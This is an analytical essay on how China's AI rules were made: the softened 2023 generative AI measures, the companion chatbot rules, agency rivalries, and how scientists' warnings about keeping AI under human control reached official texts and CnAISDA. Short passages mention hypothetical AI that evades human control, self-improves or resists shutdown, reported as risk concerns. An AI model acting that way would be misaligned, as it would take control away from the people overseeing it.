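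Brussee argues that the exemption for non-public uses overturned a core principle of the draft by freeing research and industrial automation from the rules. But the draft's Chinese text can be read as applying only to people who develop or use generative AI to serve the public, and Sun and Zeng say the draft left the meaning of "public" unclear. The CAC may therefore have given up less than it seemed to.

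Two of the deletions also changed less than they seem to have. The fine would have applied only where no existing law set a penalty. The other deleted clause told providers to make users register under their real names, which the deep synthesis rules, which cover AI-generated text, already required. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, nonetheless concluded from its deletion that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously.

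Some changes made the measures stricter. The final version lets the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. ChatGPT did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao had been offering logins. Sun and Zeng think inspectors can now demand the training data itself, whereas the draft mentioned only descriptions of it. The CAC made concessions on cost and technical feasibility but hardly any on politics, and chatbots still had to uphold "socialist core values".

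### Who pressed for the changes

In *Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan give most of the credit to China's AI policy specialists and companies. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot, a month before the draft appeared, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Sun and Zeng add the phone maker Xiaomi, the facial recognition companies SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, and research institutes under the industry ministry, MIIT.

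The legal scholar Zhang Linghan made the best-known argument for a softer approach. She took the title of one analysis from the phrase, common in Party circles, that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. This was shrewd because it let people ask for lighter rules without asking the Party to care less about security. The newsletter Geopolitechs says Zhang has contributed actively to consultations on Chinese AI rules, but Carnegie does not trace any clause of the measures to her.

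The dates leave it unclear how much the public comments mattered. The comment period closed on May 10, and according to Sun and Zeng the CAC approved the final version internally on May 23. The agencies dated it July 10 and published it three days later. If the text was more or less settled by May 23, the CAC had decided to retreat within two weeks of the deadline, and possibly before it. If the text changed a lot after that, the other agencies probably asked for the changes. Brussee also warns that closed-door talks may continue during a comment period, so the comments may not explain every change.

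The most important of the other agencies was the economic planning commission, the NDRC. Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists it directly after the CAC. This is weaker evidence of its influence than Singer and Sheehan suggest, because the other five agencies (education, science, industry, police and broadcasting) appear in the same order as on the CAC's general guidance on algorithms in September 2021, so the order probably follows a customary ranking.

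The NDRC's decision to sign at all is more telling, since it had signed neither of the earlier regulations. It had a new job coordinating AI policy, and it was also promoting a procedure for checking whether other agencies' new rules would hurt the economy, especially business confidence. Jia and Wang report that in the week the measures came out, the NDRC endorsed several technology companies' AI projects and Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies.

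The final text adds articles that encourage innovation, computing infrastructure and the sharing of public data. Sun and Zeng expect the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, not the CAC, to oversee this promotional work. The NDRC may well have asked for these articles, but no published account describes the negotiations.

Brussee's wider comparison gives some support to the idea that co-signatories matter. CAC documents issued by more agencies tended to change more after the public draft. The correlation is modest, at 0.25 or 0.38 depending on how he measures the change, and with 25 documents neither figure is statistically significant. The correlation becomes much stronger when he removes one exception, a set of security review rules that had 13 co-issuers and barely changed. The generative AI measures had the second-highest number of issuers, so they account for part of the pattern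 they are supposed to illustrate.

He also found that drafts changed less where the CAC was likely to have firm preferences. There, the typical draft and final version had 78 percent of their distinct words in common, compared with 53 percent where its preferences were weaker. Neither public controversy nor the novelty of the subject made a clear difference. The result on novelty is some evidence against Sheehan's suggestion that debate on AI was unusually open partly because the subject was new. However, Brussee sorted the documents into these categories himself, and he studied only public consultations, while much of the influence Sheehan describes is private.

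### The cycle of control and growth

Singer and Sheehan see the easing of 2023 as part of a longer cycle, in which Beijing loosens its controls on AI when it feels technologically behind and tightens them when it feels strong. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Leading agency | Economy and AI industry | Main policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Science ministry (MOST) | Growth of about 6.5%; 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017 | AI development plan, few rules |
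| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Growth of 8.4% in 2021; Chinese companies dominate facial recognition | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis |
| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; Chinese chatbots well behind ChatGPT | Softened generative AI measures |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Undecided | DeepSeek-R1 competes with the best American models; venture funding for AI start-ups falls by almost half | Labels for AI-generated content |

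The economy and the AI industry were both strong in the second period and both weak in the third. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 broke this pattern, because the leaders regained their confidence in Chinese AI while the economy was still struggling. Their confidence gave them a reason to tighten the rules, but the weak economy gave them a reason to leave the rules alone. Singer and Sheehan did not predict which the leaders would do.

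Singer and Sheehan call this the first time since 2017 that the two factors had moved in opposite directions, but the first period does not fit that description well. Growth was steady then, so by their reasoning China could have imposed strict rules, yet it wrote very few. They attribute this to a belief that China still had to catch up technologically. If so, the two factors already favored different policies in 2017, and the technological one had more influence. Chinese officials may also have had less to regulate then.

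A second problem with the theory is that nobody can observe the leaders' confidence directly. Singer and Sheehan infer it from growth rates, market shares and, in part, the policies themselves. They therefore risk circular reasoning, taking a softer rule as evidence that the leaders felt weak and then using that feeling to explain the rule.

Regulators sometimes retreat because their rules don't work. Brussee writes that the CAC's 2022 rules on sending data abroad overwhelmed its local offices, which at first granted only a handful of licences. The CAC reversed many of the restrictions in 2024. The reversal fits the cycle, since it came in the "Catch-Up" period and helped business, but the rules had also failed in practice.

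### How the cycle fits with the funnel

If the cycle is real, Baidu and the scholars succeeded in 2023 largely because the leadership already wanted what they were asking for. The same arguments might have failed in 2021. This explanation gives the leaders a much larger role than the funnel did.

The two papers are still compatible if the funnel explains what the rules contain and the cycle explains how strict they are. For example, in 2021 the agencies more than tripled the maximum fine in the recommendation rules before finalizing them, and in 2023 they deleted a fine with the same maximum from the generative AI measures. Both drafts came from the same agency less than two years apart, and the change in the economy explains the difference better than anything scholars had written about fines.

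This division holds only partly, because a regulation's strictness depends on its individual clauses. The research exemption, for example, is part of the content of the generative AI measures and may also be their largest single concession.

The timing of the April draft shows how the two explanations could fit together. The CAC published a very strict draft more than four months into the "Catch-Up" period, when the cycle would predict a lenient one. Singer and Sheehan say the regulators at first stuck to their usual approach. So the drafters either didn't learn of the leaders' change of mood or learned of it late. The change seems to have taken effect only when companies and scholars objected and the NDRC joined the process. On this reading, the experts still mattered because they showed which clauses hindered what the leaders wanted.

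### The AI law that has not arrived

Several forecasts in Sheehan's 2023 paper can now be checked. The boldest concerned a national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a draft that year. Sheehan thought the draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, followed by six to eighteen months of revision, although he noted that there were no firm deadlines. He based this forecast on the history of Chinese internet regulation, in which ministries issued narrow rules for years before the legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017.

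Almost two years after the end of that window, officials were still promising to speed up work on an AI law. In March 2026 the head of the legislature said only that it would step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). The State Council went a little further in May with a plan to accelerate a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). On November 3, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, again promised faster progress, along with separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. Caixin noted in its report that China still had no national law devoted to AI.

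Three days later the legislature ended a session in which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica, but no AI law. It also ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

Scholars have drafted AI laws without waiting for the government. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had a full draft ready by August 2023, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) discusses. A second group, led by Zhang Linghan, wrote another, which CSET has translated. Zhejiang University produced a third in October 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* points out that none has legal force. Reverse engineering would normally miss these drafts, yet they show that some of the country's most influential AI scholars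 have proposed whole laws for three years without getting one.

Singer and Sheehan explain the delay as part of the turn towards growth after ChatGPT. In 2023 Sheehan saw the narrow rules as groundwork for a "capstone" law. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026) instead presents them as China's alternative to a comprehensive law like the European Union's, and quotes the official catchphrase "small, fast, flexible". Both descriptions could prove right if a law eventually follows, but he was wrong about the timing.

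In the meantime, the legislature amended the existing Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, with effect from January 2026. It added an article that supports AI research and calls for ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is very general and does not specify what developers must do.

### Which agencies gained and lost

Sheehan also thought that the CAC's lead might weaken as regulation moved beyond online content. The forecast is hard to get badly wrong because he said only that this could happen, but he gave a reason that can be checked.

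The CAC has kept its lead on matters close to online content. In March 2025 it issued rules requiring visible labels on AI-generated material and hidden ones in the file's metadata. The rules took effect on September 1 that year, the same day as a national standard with the technical details. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese specialists celebrated the timing as a breakthrough, because companies had waited months for the standard on how to comply with the generative AI measures. The CAC also led the rules on companion chatbots.

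Other agencies have taken the lead on other subjects. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on AI technologies. MIIT is listed first among the agencies that wrote new rules on AI ethics, which require companies and universities to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones. According to CSET's translation of the draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a final trial version came out in April 2026. The NDRC coordinates policy across the ministries. Sheehan was therefore right about the CAC, and for the reason he gave. He also correctly expected MIIT's role to grow as regulation reached industrial uses.

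His forecast that the science ministry, MOST, might gain influence has gone badly so far. He made it because a new Party commission on science would probably sit inside the ministry, and because the draft generative AI measures regulated how developers train their models, which is closer to research. MOST did sign the final measures, but they exempted research that does not lead to a public service, which removed much of the reason for involving a research ministry. MOST had also led the early work on AI ethics, but the new ethics rules list it fourth, after MIIT, the CAC and the NDRC.

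### The companion rules as a test

The CAC published its draft rules on companion chatbots in the last days of 2025, so they can test Carnegie's cycle as well as its funnel.

Singer and Sheehan emphasize American lawsuits over suicides as the trigger for the concern. China had an earlier scandal of its own in 2023, when app stores removed Glow, a companion app from the Chinese company MiniMax, after complaints about sexual content, according to Dao Insights' *Chatbot breakup*. A product manager later said that 80 percent of Glow's users had had explicit or borderline conversations with the characters they created. The American cases explain the clauses on self-harm better than Glow does, but Glow had given officials a domestic reason to look at these apps two years before the draft.

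Several provisions have plausible sources outside the top leadership. The draft required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours. California had passed a law two months earlier requiring a similar reminder after three hours, and Singer and Sheehan suspect that the resemblance is not a coincidence, since Chinese specialists follow American legislation closely. China's own limits on video games for children are just as likely a source. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft, like the final generative AI measures, left out systems that companies use internally. The CAC's April 2023 draft had lacked this exemption, so including it from the start this time suggests that the CAC had learned from that episode.

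Other parts of the draft were ambitious. If a user clearly brought up self-harm, a human employee had to take over from the chatbot. Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in what seemed to be a private conversation could make things worse. The draft also barred chatbots from imitating the relatives of elderly users. The clause on consent to training went well beyond existing standards, which only required companies to let people opt out.

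The funnel explains these contents reasonably well, since experts, foreign laws and older Chinese rules can account for much of the draft without any instruction from Xi. The cycle is harder to apply because it makes no clear prediction when AI companies are strong and the economy is weak, so either a strict or a lenient rule would have fit it. The CAC published a demanding draft and then a final version that was softer overall, as it had done with the generative AI measures in 2023, when China felt it was behind. The CAC may tend to ask for more in its drafts than it expects to get, whatever the leaders' mood. Two cases cannot settle this, and the fines in the recommendation rules became tougher between the draft and the final version.

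In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan thought it unlikely that the CAC would impose such heavy duties on every chatbot. They expected it might instead regulate emotional interaction wherever it occurred. Companies running general-purpose chatbots acted as if the rules applied to them. According to Dao Insights, Tencent's Yuanbao removed its feature for creating custom characters in June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen shut theirs down on July 15, the day the rules took effect. Doubao sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate ByteDance app, but they could not transfer their chat histories.

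Even the softened rules made three of China's largest technology companies withdraw a feature from adults as well as children. Just Security notes that the final rules apply to both, and cites a prediction that people aged 18 to 24 will make up about 65 percent of the market by 2027.

### Whether regulation held Chinese companies back

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for testing powerful AI models before their release. He had cancelled an earlier version because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sheehan replied the next day that China's AI regulations had been the most burdensome in the world for four years, during which its companies had largely caught up with American ones.

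He does not claim that regulation caused this. He thinks researchers, capital and computing power matter much more than policy, and he concedes that the generative AI measures did some harm at first. Some companies waited months for approval, and others switched from chatbots to industrial uses of AI. But the regulations were narrow, left the details to standards that companies helped to write, and became less burdensome as officials learned about the technology. China's best models were far behind when the measures took effect in mid-2023, but by early 2025 DeepSeek was frightening American investors.

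This is good evidence against the claim that any serious regulation makes a country fall behind, but it doesn't rule out that regulation slowed Chinese companies, since nobody knows how fast they would have moved without it. Sheehan also acknowledges that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year, which he attributes to capital and computing power.

Carnegie's own account of 2023 raises a more specific difficulty. DeepSeek caught up under the softened rules, which exempted research and no longer demanded perfect training data. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing softened them because it feared for China's competitiveness. If they are right, the Chinese leadership believed in 2023 that strict AI rules could slow its companies, much as Trump did in 2026. The stricter April draft never took effect, so it did not show whether this was true.

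## How scientists' warnings about AI have reached official documents

The rules that Carnegie has traced in detail deal mainly with online content. Some of China's most respected computer scientists have a different worry, that a very capable AI system could act in ways nobody can direct or stop. Chinese journalists investigated the delivery riders' injuries, but they have had no accident of this kind to investigate. So if the scientists' warnings have affected policy, the scientists probably had to take them to officials themselves.

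Sheehan argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (August 2024) that concern about AI safety appeared among elite scientists around 2020, grew quickly after ChatGPT came out and then began to gain some acceptance among top policymakers.

### Professors and executives

Sheehan's explanation starts with the people who influence policy. Technology executives often dominate debates about AI policy in the United States, whereas Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, add that academics often advise senior Party leaders. University groups also produced much of China's technical research on AI safety, while the leading companies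 published relatively little, so officials often heard from people who studied the problem.

This contrast is more convincing as a description of public debate than of influence in general. Companies lobbied over the generative AI measures and helped write the standard for testing chatbots. Soon after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi.

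Academics are not independent of the Party either. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities follow national objectives. A professor can warn about AI but would be unwise to argue from that warning that China should fall behind.

### The scientists and their channels

The most direct channel is a Politburo study session, in which an expert lectures the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, led the first one on AI in 2018, and he was still the only scientist to have led one on AI when Sheehan wrote in 2024. Gao co-wrote his paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, about three years after the session. His lecture is evidence that the leaders were willing to learn from him, but Sheehan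 does not report that he warned them about AGI.

Ministries also have expert committees. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chaired the committee at the science ministry (MOST) that wrote the 2021 ethical norms. He also advises the State Council. Of the scholars Carnegie names, he has the best-documented connection to an official text on human control.

Andrew Yao's influence depends more on his reputation. He won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, during a thirty-year career in the United States, and returned to China in 2004. Graduates of his "Yao Class" at Tsinghua have founded several of the country's leading AI start-ups. In 2024 Xi replied to a letter from Yao with a public letter congratulating him on twenty years of work in China, according to Sheehan's interview with Colville (2024), *How China Thinks About AI Safety*.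 Neither Sheehan nor Singer and colleagues mention anything in Xi's letter about AI safety.

Yao said bluntly at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The conference is China's most prominent AI event, so his warning was evidently acceptable there.

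Former officials can use contacts from their old jobs. Fu Ying, once a vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a centre for international security at Tsinghua that has long held talks on AI with American think tanks. In 2019 she led work on principles that included keeping AI *anquan* and controllable. In February 2025 she became the public champion of CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

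The last channel is international. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and warned it about possible human extinction. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement by the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yao is one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint warnings. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI developers.

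Chinese officials may take a warning more seriously when foreign scientists of the same rank make it too. But joint statements can also make the warning look like a foreign concern, although Carnegie's papers give no example of an official dismissing a warning for that reason.

These people form a small circle. Yao, Xue and Fu work at Tsinghua, and Zeng sits on the science ministry's committee. Yao and Xue also helped write a 2023 paper on extreme AI risks with the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Officials may therefore have heard the same few opinions through several channels.

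### The path of one phrase

The idea that AI must stay under human control can be followed through six texts.

| Date | Text | Who produced it | What it contains | Known link to the scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Paper on AGI risks | Seven researchers, including Gao | Ways to keep AGI from escaping control | They wrote it |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms | Expert committee of the science ministry | AI "always under human control" | Xue chaired the committee |
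| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Unnamed drafters; Xi introduced it | The same phrase | Wording shared with the committee's documents |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Party leadership | A system for supervising AI safety | Timing only |
| April 2025 | Account of a Politburo study session | Party leadership | "Unprecedented risks"; monitoring and emergency response | Timing only |
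| November 2026 | Account of the Xi–Trump talks | Xinhua, the state news agency | AI "always remains under human control" | A phrase Xi already used |

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to three sources: models that people cannot interpret, algorithms and hardware that fail, and an autonomous consciousness that people cannot control. It proposes judging an AGI by its abilities, motivation and behaviour, and placing strict limits on its basic values. Sheehan highlights a passage about an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. The researchers wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

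Sheehan calls *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* Gao's paper, but Gao is the last of seven authors. The sixth, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, had written about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015. Much of the paper's argument came from abroad. Its reference list includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author, Dario Amodei, now heads the American AI company Anthropic. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay that borrows Sheehan's "world of ideas", describes the paper as meandering and at times confused. In one place "consciousness" seems to mean an ability to learn efficiently, and in another a tendency to evade human control.

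The paper's funding matters more for policy than its originality. An advisory project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded it, so the researchers were contributing to policy advice as well as to science. The project's title combined AI *anquan* with "independent and controllable" development, a phrase that usually refers to China's control over its own technology, so two meanings of control were mixed from the start.

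The ethical norms followed in September 2021, less than four months after the paper went online, and this time scholars wrote the official document themselves. The committee that drafted the norms had existed under the science ministry since February 2019, according to the South China Morning Post. Its members were AI and public policy specialists from universities and research institutions, according to China Daily's *New principles in place for future AI growth*.

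It is less certain whether they were thinking about runaway AI. In CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the sentence on human control ends a passage about people's rights to refuse an AI service, withdraw from it and shut a system down. The announcement mentions public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. People might want a right to shut systems down because they feared AGI or just because they were tired of intrusive software. Sheehan told Colville that the ministry had made "explicit references to the loss of human control" before ChatGPT, but the sentence, though explicit about human control, is much less explicit about how people might lose it.

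The only known connections between the norms and Gao's paper are their dates and a general similarity. The committee was also already thinking about advanced AI before the paper appeared. Its first set of principles, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), called for research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI".

Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, in a speech to foreign leaders at the Belt and Road Forum, according to Akin Gump's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Sheehan points out that the initiative repeats the committee's phrase about human control. In the version published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the same sentence also calls for trustworthy AI that people can review, monitor and trace. The same four qualities appear in the committee's 2019 principles, where DigiChina translated them as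 auditability, supervisability, traceability and trustworthiness. The preceding sentence of the initiative calls for "agile governance", the heading of one of the committee's principles.

The phrase, the four qualities and the term "agile governance" all appear within two sentences of the initiative, so whoever drafted it very probably had the committee's documents, or something based on them, at hand. This overlap is better evidence for Sheehan's case than the single phrase he cites, because one short phrase could be a coincidence and "agile governance" is a fairly common term.

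The committee had also borrowed from Xi. Its 2019 principles open with the aim of making AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, which Xi had demanded in 2018. The experts expanded his general formula, and he later used part of their version. The phrase "mainstream values" moved between Xi and *People's Daily* in much the same way.

The link between scientists' warnings and official documents is harder to trace after 2023. In July 2024, Party leaders met at the Third Plenum to set economic and social policy for the next five years. The plenum's decision called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official translation. This clause does not include the phrase about human control, so its connection to the warnings has to be inferred from its meaning and timing.

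Sheehan interprets the clause by its position in the document. It appears in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up in a different section. He is confident that the leaders did not mean content control, and thinks they probably meant threats as large as industrial disasters or epidemics. Later official texts made their meaning less clear. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not runaway AI. A *People's Daily* article by a senior official from Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns, calling for research on the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models".

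Yao and other scientists had spoken about AI safety in Shanghai only a few weeks before the plenum. That was probably too late to add much to such an important document, so any influence they had must have come earlier.

In April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session devoted to AI. The official account warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues say that Xi's speech at the session suggests the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership. Two months before the session, the group had asked for early warning thresholds for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. But the Third Plenum decision had already used the language of monitoring and early warning for biological threats. The Party could have taken that language from its own disaster planning, so the similarity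 is much weaker evidence of the group's influence than the four qualities in Xi's initiative.

By 2026 the phrase from the ethical norms had become part of China's diplomacy with the United States. Xi told Trump at the White House in September that both countries should maintain human control over AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, he called for joint efforts to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

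Xinhua attributes these words to Xi alone and does not report that Trump agreed. Trump warned at the Shenzhen talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi has used the phrase in speeches for three years, so his using it again is no evidence of new advice from scientists, though it does mean that his government still finds the phrase useful.

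### The delivery riders' clause as a standard of proof

The clause on delivery workers gives a rough standard for judging these links, because the evidence for it included matching text, contact between the two agencies and testimony from advisers. For Xi's 2023 initiative, the evidence from wording is nearly as good. The drafters could also easily get the text, since the committee's documents were public and belonged to a ministry that took part in AI diplomacy. A few weeks after Xi's speech, China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and former AI researcher, to the British AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

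Nobody involved in drafting the initiative, the plenum decision or the 2025 Politburo account has publicly explained where the passages on AI came from. Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews for their study of CnAISDA but wrote only that the group "may be" influencing the leaders. When Colville asked how well the top leaders understand AI, Sheehan answered, "we don't really know". He said that any influence from Yao on the higher levels of government has to be inferred from circumstantial evidence.

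Some of the best-known warnings also came too late to have caused Xi's initiative. Yao and Xue's paper with Hinton and Bengio appeared in October 2023, the month of Xi's speech, and the first of the scientists' international dialogues came shortly afterward. Officials had surely drafted the initiative by then. The extinction statement of May 2023 and a full-day forum on AI safety in Beijing that June were early enough to influence it, but nobody has shown that they did.

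The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that experts on an official committee gave the leadership a sentence about human control. The scientists' warnings after 2022 probably gave that sentence a more serious meaning, though this is far from proven. The scientists' influence on the plenum decision and the Politburo session is plausible mostly because no other group in China was arguing so publicly about catastrophic risks from AI.

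Reverse engineering is also less reliable here because the scientists' main demand can be stated in ordinary words. An official who had never heard of Gao or Yao could easily write that people should control machines.

### Diplomacy, sovereignty and weapons

Carnegie offers two other explanations for the official language. The first is that China wants a place in international talks on AI. Chinese officials have often worried that other countries will write the rules without them. Signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI, kept China in the discussion and committed it to nothing new. Singer and colleagues think this motive was probably the main reason the government backed CnAISDA.

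The text of Xi's initiative supports this explanation. It opposes technological monopolies, "unilateral coercive measures" and "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. These complaints are clearly about American restrictions. The initiative lists human control among several good practices for developers. Xi presented the initiative to an audience largely from developing countries.

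Talking about AI risks has since brought China some of the recognition it wanted. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Diplomacy may explain why China adopted the scientists' language in 2023, but it is a poor explanation for the later Third Plenum decision. That document sets domestic policy, and its clause on AI comes in a list of dangers to the Chinese public. If the leaders only wanted to impress foreigners, they had little reason to put it there. The Politburo's call for emergency response systems is also addressed mainly to Chinese officials.

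The scientists' behaviour is some evidence that they are sincere. Most of the statements Logogram examined were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many were speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant to deceive foreigners. However, Logogram thinks some experts, especially those who took up AI safety recently and have done little work on it, may comment on it partly to join a global class of farsighted visionaries.

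The second explanation is that the Party already wanted the state to control technology, which is how Sheehan interprets the leaders' earlier calls for "controllable" AI. The Party may have easily accepted the scientists' demand that AI remain under human control partly because it sounded so similar. The scientists would still have had influence, but when an official repeats the demand, it is hard to know whether he is worried about humans losing control of AI or about the state losing control of it.

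Military policy is a third possible source. In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador presented a position paper on military uses of AI at a UN conference on conventional weapons. According to CNA (2021), an American research organization, the paper stated that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". This was less than three months after the ethical norms came out, and the diplomats had their own reason to care about human control, since the conference dealt with weapons. The Foreign Ministry could therefore have brought the general idea to Xi's initiative without help from computer scientists.

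The weapons paper does not account for the closer matches in wording, though. The word "always" and the list of four qualities appear in the committee's documents but not in the quoted sentence on weapons. The initiative's drafters may well have combined the two sources, using the committee's wording for an idea already familiar to diplomats.

### How near the danger is

Scientists have also given the leadership differing advice. At the Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Zhou has proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. He has also put resources into safety, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models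 for dangerous abilities.

The views of Gao's co-author Huang Tiejun have been harder to classify. In 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the largest models for six months. In 2024 he predicted that AI would be able to do everything humans can do within twenty years. By mid-2025 he was saying that people should build better defences rather than slow AI down, though he did not take back his support for the pause. Logogram notes that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Huang chairs, has not produced much safety research.

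Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said in 2022 that researchers had expected to lose control of machines only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had "already lost control" of quite primitive ones. He was talking about the unreliability of neural networks, and his examples of harm were deepfake fraud and biased algorithms. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such problems.

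Gao, Yao, Zhou, Huang and Zhang could all agree that AI should always remain under human control, but they would probably disagree about what to do next year. Yao's view would require a large and immediate change in research priorities, whereas Gao's would leave time for China to catch up with the United States first. China's leaders also have a strong economic reason to prefer Gao's view. Even a Politburo that listened carefully to its scientists could therefore endorse the phrase and put off costly requirements for developers.

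## Whether the warnings have changed what developers must do

In practice, a Chinese company must test a chatbot's model for subversive content, discrimination, copyright infringement and other problems before offering the chatbot to the public. No binding national rule in force by December 2026 appears to require a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it would resist a shutdown. Since 2024 China has gained a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, a set of company promises and three versions of an official risk framework, but none of these can force a developer to do anything.

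### CnAISDA, a safety institute that does not test

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Both institutes test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues describe the fifteen months it took them to get one.

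In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference publicly welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute. After the Party's Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision that July, rival groups began to compete for the role, setting up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai. Several websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, who had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, showed a United Nations audience a slide in September that named a national research network. He later led a separate institute for the city of Beijing. Rumours of an official announcement circulated for months before CnAISDA appeared at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

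CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. Its founders included most of the competing candidates, so the government did not have to choose between them. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising member because it has done little on AI. It also belongs to the industry ministry, and it coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development among so many people concerned with safety.

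CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. Its website seems to exist only in English, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying, CnAISDA's public champion, wrote that it had government support, but no ministry has said it is the sponsor. Singer and colleagues think the sponsor could be the economic planning commission, the NDRC.

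The founders also adjusted their language to their audience. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name reverses the order. In the English version of the statement they presented in Paris, they ask governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. In the Chinese version, they ask for early warning about such systems but don't mention thresholds. A translator may have added the word, but thresholds are the part of the request that could eventually bind developers, because they fix a point at which someone has to act.

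Some of CnAISDA's members test models. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy have run evaluations for problems ranging from answers harmful to China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, although Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of these evaluations. China therefore has people who can test models, but it has not given them the authority to examine a model before its release.

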